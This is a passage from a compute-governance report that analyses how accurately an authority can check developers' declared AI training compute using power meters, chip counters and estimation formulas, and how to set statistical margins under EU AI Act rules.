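Estimating compute from power also magnifies errors. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, ran almost 3,000 small training jobs on six chip models. Power rose roughly in a straight line with utilisation, but the line was different for each chip model. Using one line per chip model, they predicted power with an average error of about 10%. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size (the number of examples a chip processes at once) cut the error to about 1%.

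An authority would have to use such a line in reverse, to estimate utilisation from power. On the A100, each extra percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts at 35% utilisation, both illustrative figures. A 10% error in power is 30 watts, which corresponds to 6.7 points of utilisation, or 19% of the compute. The error nearly doubles because much of the electricity a chip draws does not depend on how much arithmetic it does. At the smallest batch size, utilisation was below 1.3%, but the chips drew about 60% as much power as at the largest. Nobody would train a large model so inefficiently, but the result shows that power is a poor measure of compute without information about the workload.

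All these tests involved cooperative operators. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, power measurements alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A verifier with much more information could reduce that to 0.059 times declared capacity.

Power meters are better at showing whether chips are training a model than at measuring how much compute they use. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training in April, but two papers now report some. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives rates from simulations, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives them from a laboratory, where the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Neither method estimates total FLOP.

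### An experiment with two V100 chips

One experiment in 2026 tested the whole calculation from power readings to a FLOP total. The researcher ran small language models on randomly generated tokens, using two linked V100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips introduced in 2017. The 91 configurations differed in features such as model width and depth, text length and batch size. The researcher dropped three that kept the chips active less than 80% of the time and ran the remaining 88 ten times each. The true totals came from software that calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

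The estimator received three signals: the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and how much data passed between them. It had no access to the training code. Its formula was much like the one above, with extra terms for the energy spent moving data.

The researcher calibrated the formula on two-thirds of the configurations, estimated the FLOP of the remaining third, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The formula's median absolute error was 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network given all three signals and each job's duration had the lowest median error, 10.4%. When the researcher tried to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst undercount was 41%.

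The median error was 10.4%, so half the workloads had larger errors. This is a reason for an authority to use power readings as a rough check on a declaration rather than as the basis for a narrow margin.

The experiment cannot establish how well the method would work on a frontier cluster. It used two chips in one workstation, whereas a frontier cluster has tens of thousands of newer chips and much of its communication runs over networks between servers. All 88 workloads used 16-bit arithmetic, while developers now often mix formats. The researcher also calibrated and tested the estimator on the same two chips. If both chips' power sensors read 5% high, the calibration would have corrected for the error, but the same formula could give inaccurate estimates when an authority applied it to other chips.

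### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Errors on individual chips tend to cancel across a large cluster if they are independent. If each chip's reading has an independent standard uncertainty of 10% and all the chips do the same amount of work, the uncertainty of the total over N chips is 10% ÷ √N. For the invented run, with 16,384 chips, that would be 10% ÷ 128, or about 0.08%.

A calibration error shared by every chip stays the same percentage of the FLOP count regardless of cluster size. If an authority's figure for energy per operation is 10% too low, its FLOP estimate will be about 11% too high, whether it is measuring one chip or 16,384.

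Most of the errors that matter in a large run are shared across chips. The V100 estimator's errors, for example, came largely from differences between workloads. In a frontier run, thousands of chips do much the same work for weeks, so if the estimate is off for that workload, it will be off in the same way on nearly all of them. Padding also affects every chip that multiplies matrices of the same shape.

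The H100's two maximum clock speeds could cause an error that is easy to overlook. The tensor cores run at up to 1,830 MHz in the formats used for most training, while the rest of the chip can reach 1,980 MHz. NVIDIA's published peak computing speed is based on 1,830 MHz. If an authority divided the measured clock speed by 1,980 and multiplied by the published peak, it would undercount every H100's compute by 7.6%. The logs would still look consistent, because every chip would have the same error.

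The 5% error of the built-in power sensors is probably mostly independent from sensor to sensor. If it were fully independent, it would shrink to 0.04% over 16,384 chips. However, Yang and colleagues warn that such errors may not average out. Sensors made from the same batch of components could all err in the same direction, and if they read 1% high on average, the total would be 1% too high.

An authority therefore has to find out whether a quoted accuracy applies to one chip's reading or to the calibration shared by all the chips. Taking more readings won't reveal a shared error, but running a job of known size on the cluster might. A second method that depends on different assumptions might also reveal it, such as comparing the counters with the energy the declared workload should have used. In the invented run, a 10% shared error would change the reconciled count of 8.64×10^24 FLOP by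 0.86×10^24 FLOP, slightly more than half of the unexplained excess.

### Missing logs and uncovered chips

Gaps in the record, by contrast, can only make the total too low, and they are common. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of monitoring data from AI chips, calls incomplete data "a first-order property of operational monitoring". Some gaps result from how the operator sets up logging. NVIDIA's tensor-core counter averages over at most 30 seconds, so a system that reads it once a minute misses at least 30 seconds of activity each minute.

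An authority can fill gaps in the log with an estimate, but it should also work out how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose the invented run's log of 1.2×10^25 FLOP covered only 95% of the chip-hours. The total would be 1.2×10^25 if the chips were idle during the gaps, 1.26×10^25 if they worked at the same rate as in the logged hours, and 1.36×10^25 if they ran at peak speed throughout the gaps. Assuming the same rate is not always best, because logging may have stopped when a server crashed, in which case the chips were probably idle.

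The authority can do this calculation only if it knows how many chip-hours are missing. Billing records can supply that number for rented chips, so chip-hours are useful even when counters provide the FLOP figure.

Chips that were never in the logging system are harder to detect, since they leave no gap in the log. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for logging AI chip activity, Shavit noted that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of these chips. Many lacked the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. Old chips matter less for the largest runs as they become obsolete, but a developer could still use them for part of a run near 10^25 FLOP. A facility's electricity meter covers every chip in the building, so it could reveal chips missing from the log, but not chips in another data centre.

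## How accurate declarations are, and the tolerances already published

Declarations, like meter readings, can be wrong, because a developer's figure is an estimate even when the developer has every record of the run. Several organisations and researchers have published tolerances for such estimates, ranging from 5% to tenfold, and an authority that needed a margin quickly might borrow one. Whether it should do so depends on how large developers' errors are and what each tolerance covers.

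### Estimating compute from chip use

One of the two methods the Commission suggests is a formula that an authority can also use: chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. The developer has better inputs, because it knows which chips worked on the model and when. It can also calculate utilisation from the number of tokens its chips processed per second.

Averaging can still make a declaration inaccurate. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead of a log for every chip. Suppose a run spends half its time on 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation and the other half on 10,000 chips at 20%. On average, that is equivalent to 5,000 chips working at peak speed. But multiplying the average number of chips, 15,000, by the average utilisation, 30%, gives only 4,500, which is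 10% too low. The European Commission avoids this error by calculating compute separately for each period with a constant number of chips, then adding up the results.

Number formats can cause a larger error if the developer uses the wrong peak speed for a stage of training. When 8-bit and 16-bit jobs share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the higher 8-bit peak for all of them. This could double the estimate for the 16-bit work, but they would rather overestimate than underestimate.

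### Estimating compute from the model's design

The other method estimates compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, so it needs no chip data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared that with a more detailed calculation, which gave 4.06×10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula missed about 6% of the compute.

Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer, but the formula assumes that every token costs the same. In a standard design, attention adds roughly this share to the formula's total:

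extra share ≈ text length in tokens ÷ (12 × model width).

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and for Llama 3.1 405B it is 16,384. At this width, attention adds about 4% to the compute on texts of 8,000 tokens and 67% on texts of 131,000 tokens. Meta used the longer texts for only about 5% of the training, so the overall addition was about 7%. If Meta had used them for half the training, the addition would have been about 35%, and the simple formula would have missed a quarter of the compute.

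The Commission offers the simple formula only for large models that use all their parameters for every token, but its test for "large" seems to contain a mistake. In a footnote, it requires the parameter count to be well above one-twelfth of the text length, which is about 11,000 for a text of 131,000 tokens. Every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites applies the test to the model's width, not to its parameter count. A provider that relied on the footnote could use the simple formula for training on very long texts and understate its compute.

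The developer also has to include every stage of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but they cite an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute was used after pretraining. Counting only pretraining would therefore understate R1's compute by about a fifth. The formula can also overstate compute, because parameters frozen during a stage need only about 4 operations per token instead of 6.

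Mistakes happen even at companies with good records, as the wrong formulas in NVIDIA's training software showed.

### The comparison of 23 models

Erben and colleagues also compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68 and an R² of 0.897.

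R² measures how closely the pairs of estimates follow a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit. An R² near 0.9 is weak evidence of accuracy, because R² would be 1 even if one method always gave exactly double the other. R² also tends to be high when the models differ greatly in size. For example, if the line was fitted to logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an R² of 0.897 would leave a typical scatter of about twofold around the line.

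The average and standard deviation are more informative. Erben and colleagues treat the average of 1.4 as the higher estimate divided by the lower one, so no ratio can be below 1. If no ratio were above 2, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.5, and the reported one is higher. At least one pair must therefore have differed by more than a factor of 2, and most probably differed by less than a factor of 1.4. For instance, 21 pairs that differed by a factor of 1.2 and two that differed by a factor of 3.5 would give almost the same average and standard deviation.

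An older comparison, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), found less disagreement between the two methods. According to Erben and colleagues, it found that they usually agreed and differed by a factor of two at most, even when some inputs were guesses.

Neither comparison is a good guide to the error of a developer with full records, because outsiders have to work from what developers publish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, warns that papers often do not report compute plainly. Utilisation is usually the hardest input to find. Sevilla and colleagues advise outsiders to assume 30% for language models, while Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60%. If the true figure was 60%, an outsider who assumed 30% would estimate half the actual compute.

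Even the Commission had to assume a utilisation rate in one of its worked examples, a language model with a published training time of 370,000 H100 hours. It assumed 50% and arrived at 6.5×10^23 FLOP, but a rate of 30% would give 3.9×10^23 FLOP, which is 40% less.

A developer can look up its utilisation, so its error should usually be much smaller than a factor of 1.4. The closest published evidence is probably the NVIDIA comparison, in which hardware counters and training software disagreed by 2–12% of the compute on large jobs. But comparing methods can make a declaration look more accurate than it is. If the developer forgets a training stage in both calculations, the two estimates will agree and both will be too low.

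The two estimates may not even be independent. A developer that calculates utilisation from its token speed has already used the parameter formula to do so:

utilisation = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed).

When utilisation is calculated from 6 × parameters × tokens, multiplying it by chips, time and peak speed gives 6 × parameters × tokens again. The estimate from chip use is then the same as the design estimate. Agreement between them is useful evidence only if the utilisation figure came from another source, such as hardware counters.

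Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and the authority to compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the legal threshold. In the invented run, the design formula gives 7.0×10^24 FLOP and the chip log gives 1.2×10^25, including recomputation. Their geometric mean is 9.2×10^24, which is neither the model FLOP nor the hardware FLOP. The authority would have to adjust both estimates to the same counting rule before averaging them.

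### Forecasts before training and counts after it

Some declarations are forecasts. EU providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before training starts. Erben and colleagues describe how the uncertainty falls as the start approaches, but give no percentages. Three to twelve months before training, a developer has only a rough parameter count and an upper limit on available compute. Two to six weeks before, it has results from small-scale experiments. In the last two weeks, it has committed the chips and fixed the configuration, so it can forecast with high confidence.

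They write that after training the developer knows its compute with "complete certainty". That seems too strong, because they also stress that both methods give only an approximation and suggest that the rules include "an allowed margin of error". Still, a count made after training avoids one large source of error, changes of plan. If a developer forecasts 7.0×10^24 FLOP and then trains on 20% more data, it will use 8.4×10^24 FLOP even though its original arithmetic was correct.

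A meter records the compute actually used, so an authority should compare its reading with a count made after training. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification three to four weeks before training and a more detailed one after training ends. Without the second notification, an honest developer could have a high discrepancy ratio just because its plans changed, and a dishonest developer could falsely claim the same.

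### What the published tolerances cover

| Tolerance | Source | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Frontier Model Forum | Small operations that a developer's calculation leaves out |
| 20% | Erben and colleagues | Training techniques that need no detailed tracking |
| 30% | European Commission | The accuracy of an estimate, in the provider's best judgement |
| Twofold | Sevilla and colleagues | The largest difference found between the two estimation methods |
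| More than tenfold | Erben and colleagues | A gap between a developer's own two estimates that would be evidence of non-compliance |

The Forum allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Examples include ignoring normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a workable range, or the small component that chooses which experts process a token. The simple formula would narrowly fail this test for Llama 3.1 405B, because it missed about 6% of the compute.

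The Forum also accepts a cruder estimate, chip-days multiplied by peak speed, for deciding which models need a closer look. This estimate leaves out utilisation, so at 20–60% utilisation it would be 1.7 to 5 times too high. It is therefore useful for ruling models out, since a model whose estimate is below a threshold cannot have exceeded that threshold on those chips.

The 20% figure comes from the comparison of 23 models. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, which Erben and colleagues rounded up to 20%. They proposed that developers need not track in detail techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the authority asks. They argue such amounts are within measurement noise.

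This reasoning has two problems. First, a midpoint is always closer to both estimates than they are to each other, even if both are badly wrong, so 1.18 doesn't measure accuracy. Second, noise can raise or lower a count, but leaving out techniques can only lower it. A developer that left out almost 20% of its compute would declare slightly more than 0.80 of the true total, and a perfect meter would show a discrepancy ratio of almost 1.25. The Commission's guidelines contain no such rule.

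Erben and colleagues chose tenfold as an example of an implausible gap between a developer's chip-based and design-based estimates. It would be almost useless as a margin between metered and declared compute, because a developer could use 6×10^25 FLOP, declare 7.0×10^24, and pass with a ratio of 8.6. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures would not detect fraudulent reporting, and that twofold differences between the methods make it harder to tell fraud from ordinary disagreement.

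None of these tolerances covers the difference between metered and declared compute. Casper and colleagues would let developers use reasonable estimates when precise information is impractical to obtain, much as accountants estimate the fair value of assets. But they leave regulators or standards bodies to publish "tolerable error margins", and no such body seems to have done so for metered compute.

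### Why 30% would be a poor margin

An authority would most likely borrow the Commission's 30% tolerance, because the Commission is an enforcement body and the figure already applies to declared compute. Its guidelines let a provider use any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. For a declaration of 7.0×10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be between 4.9×10^24 and 9.1×10^24. The corresponding margin would be a discrepancy ratio of 1.30.

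The Commission's 30% tolerance applies to the reported figure. If the true total is 1.0×10^25 FLOP, a declaration of 7.0×10^24 is 30% below it, but the true total is 43% above the declaration, so the declaration would be outside the tolerance. The lowest acceptable declaration would be about 7.7×10^24 FLOP.

A margin of 1.30 leaves no separate allowance for the meter's error. Suppose a developer's true compute is 1.25 times its declaration, which is within the Commission's tolerance. If the meter reads 8% high, the discrepancy ratio will be 1.35, and the authority would flag the developer even though its estimate was accurate enough under the guidelines.

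The same 30% margin would probably be too generous for a finished run with good records. One reason the Commission gives for the tolerance is that some estimates are made before training is complete, which doesn't apply to a finished run. If a developer can count its compute to within 5%, most of the 30% margin only gives it room to understate. If the meter were perfect, the developer could declare 23% less compute than it used and still pass.

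The Commission's standard also depends on the provider's judgement, which a meter cannot record. A provider that followed the guidelines can still have a ratio of 1.35 if its honest estimate was inaccurate, while a provider with an exact count could deliberately declare a lower one and have a ratio of 1.20.

The Commission does not specify how often an estimate may fall outside the 30% range. If 95% of estimates should fall within it, the standard uncertainty is about 15%, but if only two-thirds should, it is about 30%. An authority would have to choose between these readings before using the figure in a statistical calculation.

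The invented run has a ratio of 1.23, so it would pass under a limit of 1.30, and the authority would never ask why a developer with complete records was apparently 23% off. The guidelines also call for providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an examiner could learn more from those records than from the 30% figure.

### The precision of the EU's documentation form

Providers can use the *Model Documentation Form*, a template in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), to keep the records that the AI Act requires. The version for the AI Office gives training compute to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4×10^25 FLOP. The version for national authorities gives only the order of magnitude, which is too coarse for calculating a discrepancy ratio.

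Rounding to two significant figures causes little error, at most 0.7% for a value near 7.0×10^24 and about 5% for values just above a power of ten. However, 1.04×10^25 would become 1.0×10^25, which no longer exceeds the EU threshold, so a provider that close should give more digits. The estimate may also be less accurate than two figures imply, since a provider can write 7.0×10^24 when its uncertainty is 30%. The form has a field for the estimation method but none for the uncertainty.

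Other fields on the form could support a rough check of the compute figure, but there is no field for utilisation, an important input, and providers only have to give chip-days to one significant figure. The invented run used 16,384 chips for 21.4 days, or 3.51×10^5 chip-days. This rounds to 4×10^5, so an estimate based on the rounded number would be 14% too high.

The design formula would also be hard to apply. The form covers the total number of parameters, which would overstate the compute of a mixture-of-experts model. It also covers the size of the training dataset, but not the number of passes the developer made through it. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so an estimate based on the dataset's size would be too low by a factor of 164.

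Providers also report the energy used for training, to at least two significant figures, and an authority could compare this with the declared compute. But a provider that does not know its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Such an estimate could not independently confirm the declared compute, so an examiner should first find out whether the energy figure came from a meter.

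## Combining the uncertainties into one margin

None of the published tolerances allows for errors in both the metered and declared figures, so an authority would have to work out its own margin. To do so, it needs to estimate the meter's typical error, the typical error in an honest declaration, and the uncertainty in the corrections that turn the raw log into the reconciled count. For the invented run, the illustrative values are 10%, 8% and 6% respectively. The meter's error would have to be assumed in any case, because Ansari cites an assessment that dedicated on-chip meters do not yet exist even as functional prototypes.

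### Why the calculation uses logarithms

Errors in a compute figure mostly multiply. The chip-hours formula, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also proposes for auditing cloud companies, is a product of four numbers. If the utilisation is 5% too high and the active time 3% too high, the result is 1.05 × 1.03, or about 1.08 times the true figure. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the margin calculation uses

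x = ln(reconciled count ÷ declared compute).

When the two figures agree, x is 0. A ratio of 2 gives x = 0.69 and a ratio of 0.5 gives x = −0.69, so readings that are twice or half the declared figure count as equally far off. For small errors, the logarithm is close to the percentage error written as a decimal. A reading 10% too high gives 0.095, so an uncertainty of 0.10 in x means roughly 10%.

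An error in the deduction for evaluations and restarts can also be expressed as a percentage of the reconciled count. In the invented run, the deduction was 0.36×10^24 FLOP. If half of it was unjustified, the reconciled count of 8.64×10^24 FLOP is about 2% too low.

### Adding the errors

For an honest declaration, x consists only of errors:

x = meter error + correction error − declaration error.

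The standard uncertainty, u, is the standard deviation of an error, a measure of its typical size. The usual rule for combining standard uncertainties comes from JCGM (2008), the guide to measurement uncertainty by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which eight international organisations run. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

u² = u_meter² + u_declaration² + u_correction².

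To see why, take two errors a and b. The square of their sum is a² + 2ab + b². If a and b are independent and each averages zero, the middle term also averages zero, leaving only the squares. Squaring removes the minus sign in front of the declaration error.

With the assumed values, u² = 0.10² + 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.020, so u = 0.141. This is well below the simple sum of 0.24 because independent errors partly cancel. The largest uncertainty contributes most to u, so halving the meter's uncertainty would reduce u to 0.112, while knowing the corrections perfectly would reduce it only to 0.128.

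### From uncertainty to margin

Suppose x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then 5% of accurate declarations will have an x more than 1.64 standard uncertainties above zero, and 1% will be more than 2.33 above. If z_α is the multiplier for an accepted false-alarm rate α,

margin = e^(z_α × u).

The margin depends on the accepted false-alarm rate, which is a policy choice. For u = 0.141, a 5% rate gives a margin of 1.26 and a 1% rate gives 1.39.

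The invented run has a ratio of 1.23, just below the 5% margin. Its x is 0.21, or 1.49 standard uncertainties, and about 7% of accurate declarations would produce a ratio at least that high. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the meter's uncertainty were 0.05, the 5% margin would be 1.20 and the authority would examine the run.

Engineers and inspectors have long used margins like this, called guard bands, between a limit on the true value and the corresponding limit on the measured value. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a companion guide from the same joint committee, gives the example of police enforcing a 100 km/h speed limit with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads 107 km/h or more. For metered compute with a 5% false-alarm rate, the guard band runs from a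 ratio of 1 to 1.26.

A guard band can also lie on the strict side of the limit, which makes sense when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Here, the authority would pass only ratios below 1 ÷ 1.26, or 0.79. It would then flag 95% of accurate declarations, so a strict guard band is impractical for deciding whom to examine.

### What a quoted error means

The formula requires standard uncertainties, but published accuracy figures are often given in other forms. The table applies JCGM's conversion rules to a method described as accurate to 10%.

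| What "accurate to 10%" means | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| About two-thirds of errors are below 10% | 0.10 |
| 95% of errors are below 10% | 0.05 |
| Half of errors are below 10% | 0.15 |
| No error can exceed 10% | 0.06 |

The last row gives only a bound on the error. If nothing more is known, JCGM treats every error within the bound as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of the bound divided by √3. It advises getting more data if such a component contributes much to the total uncertainty.

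Misreading these figures can change the outcome. If 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 were hard limits instead of standard uncertainties, u would be only 0.082 and the 5% margin about 1.14. The invented run would then be well over the margin. Under those limits, no accurate declaration could produce a ratio above e^0.24, or about 1.27.

The best estimator in the experiment with two V100 chips had a median error of 10.4%, which converts to a standard uncertainty of about 0.15. Using 0.15 for the meter raises u to 0.18 and the 5% margin to 1.35. The Commission's 30% tolerance, read as a hard limit, gives a declaration uncertainty of 0.17, and the 5% margin would then be 1.41 with the original values for the meter and the corrections.

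### When errors share a cause

The squares rule fails when errors are not independent. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected end to end, they have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because all ten have the same error. Adding squares would give 0.32 ohm. Uncertainties also add up this way across compute meters that share a calibration error.

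An error common to the meter and the declaration has the opposite effect, because x depends on the difference between them. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, gives the adjustment for comparing two related measurements. Applied here, it is

u² = u_meter² + u_declaration² − 2r × u_meter × u_declaration + u_correction²,

where r is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1. If the developer worked out its declaration from the same chip counters that feed the log, r might be 0.8. Then u falls to 0.085 and the 5% margin to 1.15.

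That narrower margin can give false confidence. If a faulty counter makes both the metered and declared figures 20% too low, their ratio is still 1 and the authority won't notice the error. The authority therefore still needs an independent check on the counters.

### The smallest understatement a margin can catch

Suppose a developer used f times as much compute as it declared, and its figures otherwise have the same accidental errors as an honest developer's. Its x then varies around ln f instead of 0. The authority flags the declaration if x is above z_α × u. To miss no more than a share β of such cases, it needs ln f to be at least another z_β × u higher, where z_β is the multiplier for the accepted miss rate. So ln f must be at least (z_α + z_β) × u, or

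u ≤ ln f ÷ (z_α + z_β).

If the authority accepts a 5% rate for both false alarms and misses, the two multipliers add up to 3.29. Catching a twofold understatement then requires u ≤ 0.69 ÷ 3.29 = 0.21. Catching a developer that used 30% more than it declared requires u ≤ 0.26 ÷ 3.29 = 0.08. If "a 30% understatement" instead means declaring 30% less than the true figure, f is 1.43 and u can be as high as 0.11.

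The assumed u of 0.141 is good enough for the twofold case but not for the 30% one. At this u, the smallest f that the authority would catch 95% of the time is 1.59. To lower u to the 0.08 needed for the 30% case, the authority would have to reduce all three errors by more than 40%.

The table shows the chance of catching an understatement for two values of u.

| True compute ÷ declared compute | u = 0.14, 5% false alarms | u = 0.14, 1% false alarms | u = 0.30, 5% false alarms | u = 0.30, 1% false alarms |
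|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 58% | 32% | 22% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 71% | 38% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 75% | 49% |

With a total uncertainty of u = 0.30, the margin for 1% false alarms is 2.01. A developer that used twice its declared compute would pass about half the time, because its measured ratio would typically fall almost exactly on the margin. A total of 0.30 is realistic for a weak meter, since it corresponds to a meter uncertainty of 0.28 with the other two errors unchanged. The power-based formula in the V100 experiment had a standard uncertainty of about 0.22, and the median error of 25% when the researcher tried to mislead the estimator converts to 0.37.

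### If large errors are more common than the bell curve predicts

All these percentages assume a normal distribution, but the best available data on training compute do not fit one. Pedersen and colleagues found an average gap of 6.2 percentage points between chip counters and training software. If the gaps were normally distributed, about 1% of jobs would differ by more than 20 points, but 6.7% did.

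Many of the large differences probably came from wrong formulas in the software. JCGM says measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover blunders like these. In the two cases Pedersen and colleagues describe, the mistake made the software's figure too high. If the developers had declared those figures, the ratios would have been about 0.47 and 0.63, and neither would have caused a false alarm. A developer that forgot a training stage would declare too little compute, which would raise the ratio.

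In other fields, too, measurements disagree more often than their stated uncertainties can explain. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. With normal errors, fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than five combined standard uncertainties. In comparisons between laboratories, 12% did, and even in official comparisons between national laboratories, 6% did. Bailey attributes such outliers to mistakes and to effects that nobody had thought of. At one particle accelerator, for example, stray current from local trains disturbed the magnets.

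The disagreements fitted a Student's t-distribution much better. This distribution looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails, so large errors are more common. The tails are heavier when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is lower. Its value was about 2 to 3 for most of Bailey's data and about 10 for physical measurements by six of the most experienced national laboratories. The table applies the t-distribution to the example, using u = 0.141 as the width of the curve's central part.

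| Distribution of x | False alarms at a margin of 1.26 | False alarms at a margin of 1.39 | Margin needed for 5% | Margin needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 1% | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 7% | 2% | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 10% | 5% | 1.39 | 1.90 |

A new metering system would probably be closer to the bottom row at first, because nobody would yet have tested its stated uncertainties. In that case, if the authority set a margin of 1.39 expecting to flag 1% of honest developers, it would flag 5%.

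With tails that heavy, restoring the 1% rate would mean raising the margin from 1.39 to 1.90, which would lower the chance of catching a twofold understatement from about 96% to about 63%. It would probably be better to keep the narrower margin and look for blunders during the examination, since JCGM expects a proper review of the data to find most of the large ones.

### If the meter is biased

Heavy tails mainly affect rare cases, but a meter that always reads high or low shifts the ratio for every developer. Padding can make a meter read high. Pedersen and colleagues found that when matrix dimensions did not fit the chip's blocks well, large multiplications took about 5% more operations on average than the mathematics required. At a margin of 1.26, an uncorrected 5% overcount would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%. At the same margin, a meter that reads 10% low would reduce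 the chance of catching a developer that used 1.5 times its declared compute from 89% to 68%.

When the size of a bias is known, JCGM says to correct the reading rather than enlarge the uncertainty, which would widen the margin and let more understatements through. OIML's guide to guard bands assumes these corrections have already been made.

An unknown bias is harder to deal with because it can affect all developers at once. Suppose the meter's whole uncertainty of 0.10 comes from a single calibration that the authority uses for every run. The 5% false-alarm rate is then an average over the possible calibration errors. If the calibration is exact, the authority flags 1% of accurate declarations. It flags 9% if the calibration is 10% too high, and 31% if it is 20% too high. A sudden rise in flags across several developers would therefore be a reason to recheck the meter before questioning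 the developers.

### Using test runs instead of an assumed distribution

An authority could avoid assuming a bell curve by collecting ratios from runs whose true totals it knows. Kimpson and colleagues did something similar for their detector of AI training, because there was no formula for how its readings would vary without training. They simulated permitted activity and set the threshold at the level that only 1% of the simulations exceeded. They point out that a real inspector would have to set the threshold from data it holds, using either records known to be free of training or artificial records generated from the observed ones. For compute margins, the equivalent of training-free records would be runs that the authority has already confirmed were accurately declared.

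Such runs would be scarce at first. An authority would need about a hundred of them before it could expect one to exceed a margin set so that 1% of them would. It could use fewer if it only estimated u and assumed a normal distribution, but then u itself would be uncertain. According to JCGM, a standard deviation estimated from 10 observations is uncertain by 24%, and one from 50 observations by 10%.

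OIML's guide shows how to allow for this in an example about testing farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that occurs naturally in some animals. Because the laboratory estimates its uncertainty from only ten samples of known concentration, it multiplies that uncertainty by 1.83 instead of 1.64. A sample above the resulting limit counts as suspect and gets a confirmation test, much as a flagged declaration would get an examination.

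If the authority had estimated u = 0.141 from ten test runs, the same method would give margins of 1.30 for 5% false alarms and 1.49 for 1%. With 50 test runs they would be 1.27 and 1.41, close to the original values. The test runs would have to cover the number formats, model designs and cluster sizes that developers use. The authority would also need to know each run's total compute from a source other than the meter being tested, or it would miss a shared calibration error.

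## Balancing false alarms against missed under-reporting

Once an authority knows the uncertainty u, it can calculate how many honest developers it would flag at a given margin and how many understatements it would miss. To choose a margin, it also has to judge how serious each kind of error is and how common understatement is. Nobody seems to have published estimates of either for training compute, so the values used here are illustrative.

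### What each error costs

Investigating a false alarm takes staff time. Before the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Forkast puts the Office's total staff at about 165 after further recruitment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. If one examination took half a staff-year, five false alarms a year would occupy 2.5 people, or about 6% of the 40 safety staff.

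False alarms also burden honest developers, which have to explain their job records and may have to show outsiders their code or data. Scher and Thiergart warn that re-running parts of a developer's work "could be quite invasive". Baker and colleagues describe how an unresolved case could escalate until inspectors read the developer's code directly or, in the extreme, demand that it switch off its clusters during the investigation. Developers that go through this because of a false alarm will probably cooperate less readily next time.

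A false alarm does far more harm if the authority treats it as proof. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 52*, a provider whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk can request a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence. A meter that reads too high could therefore subject a provider to six months or more of duties it does not owe.

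If the authority misses an understatement, a model can escape the safety duties that apply above the threshold. Most such models would probably do no serious harm, but the harm from one that did could far exceed the cost of an examination. A miss also weakens the rule because the developer avoids compliance costs that competitors with accurate declarations have to pay. A miss matters much less if the undeclared compute would not have changed the model's legal status.

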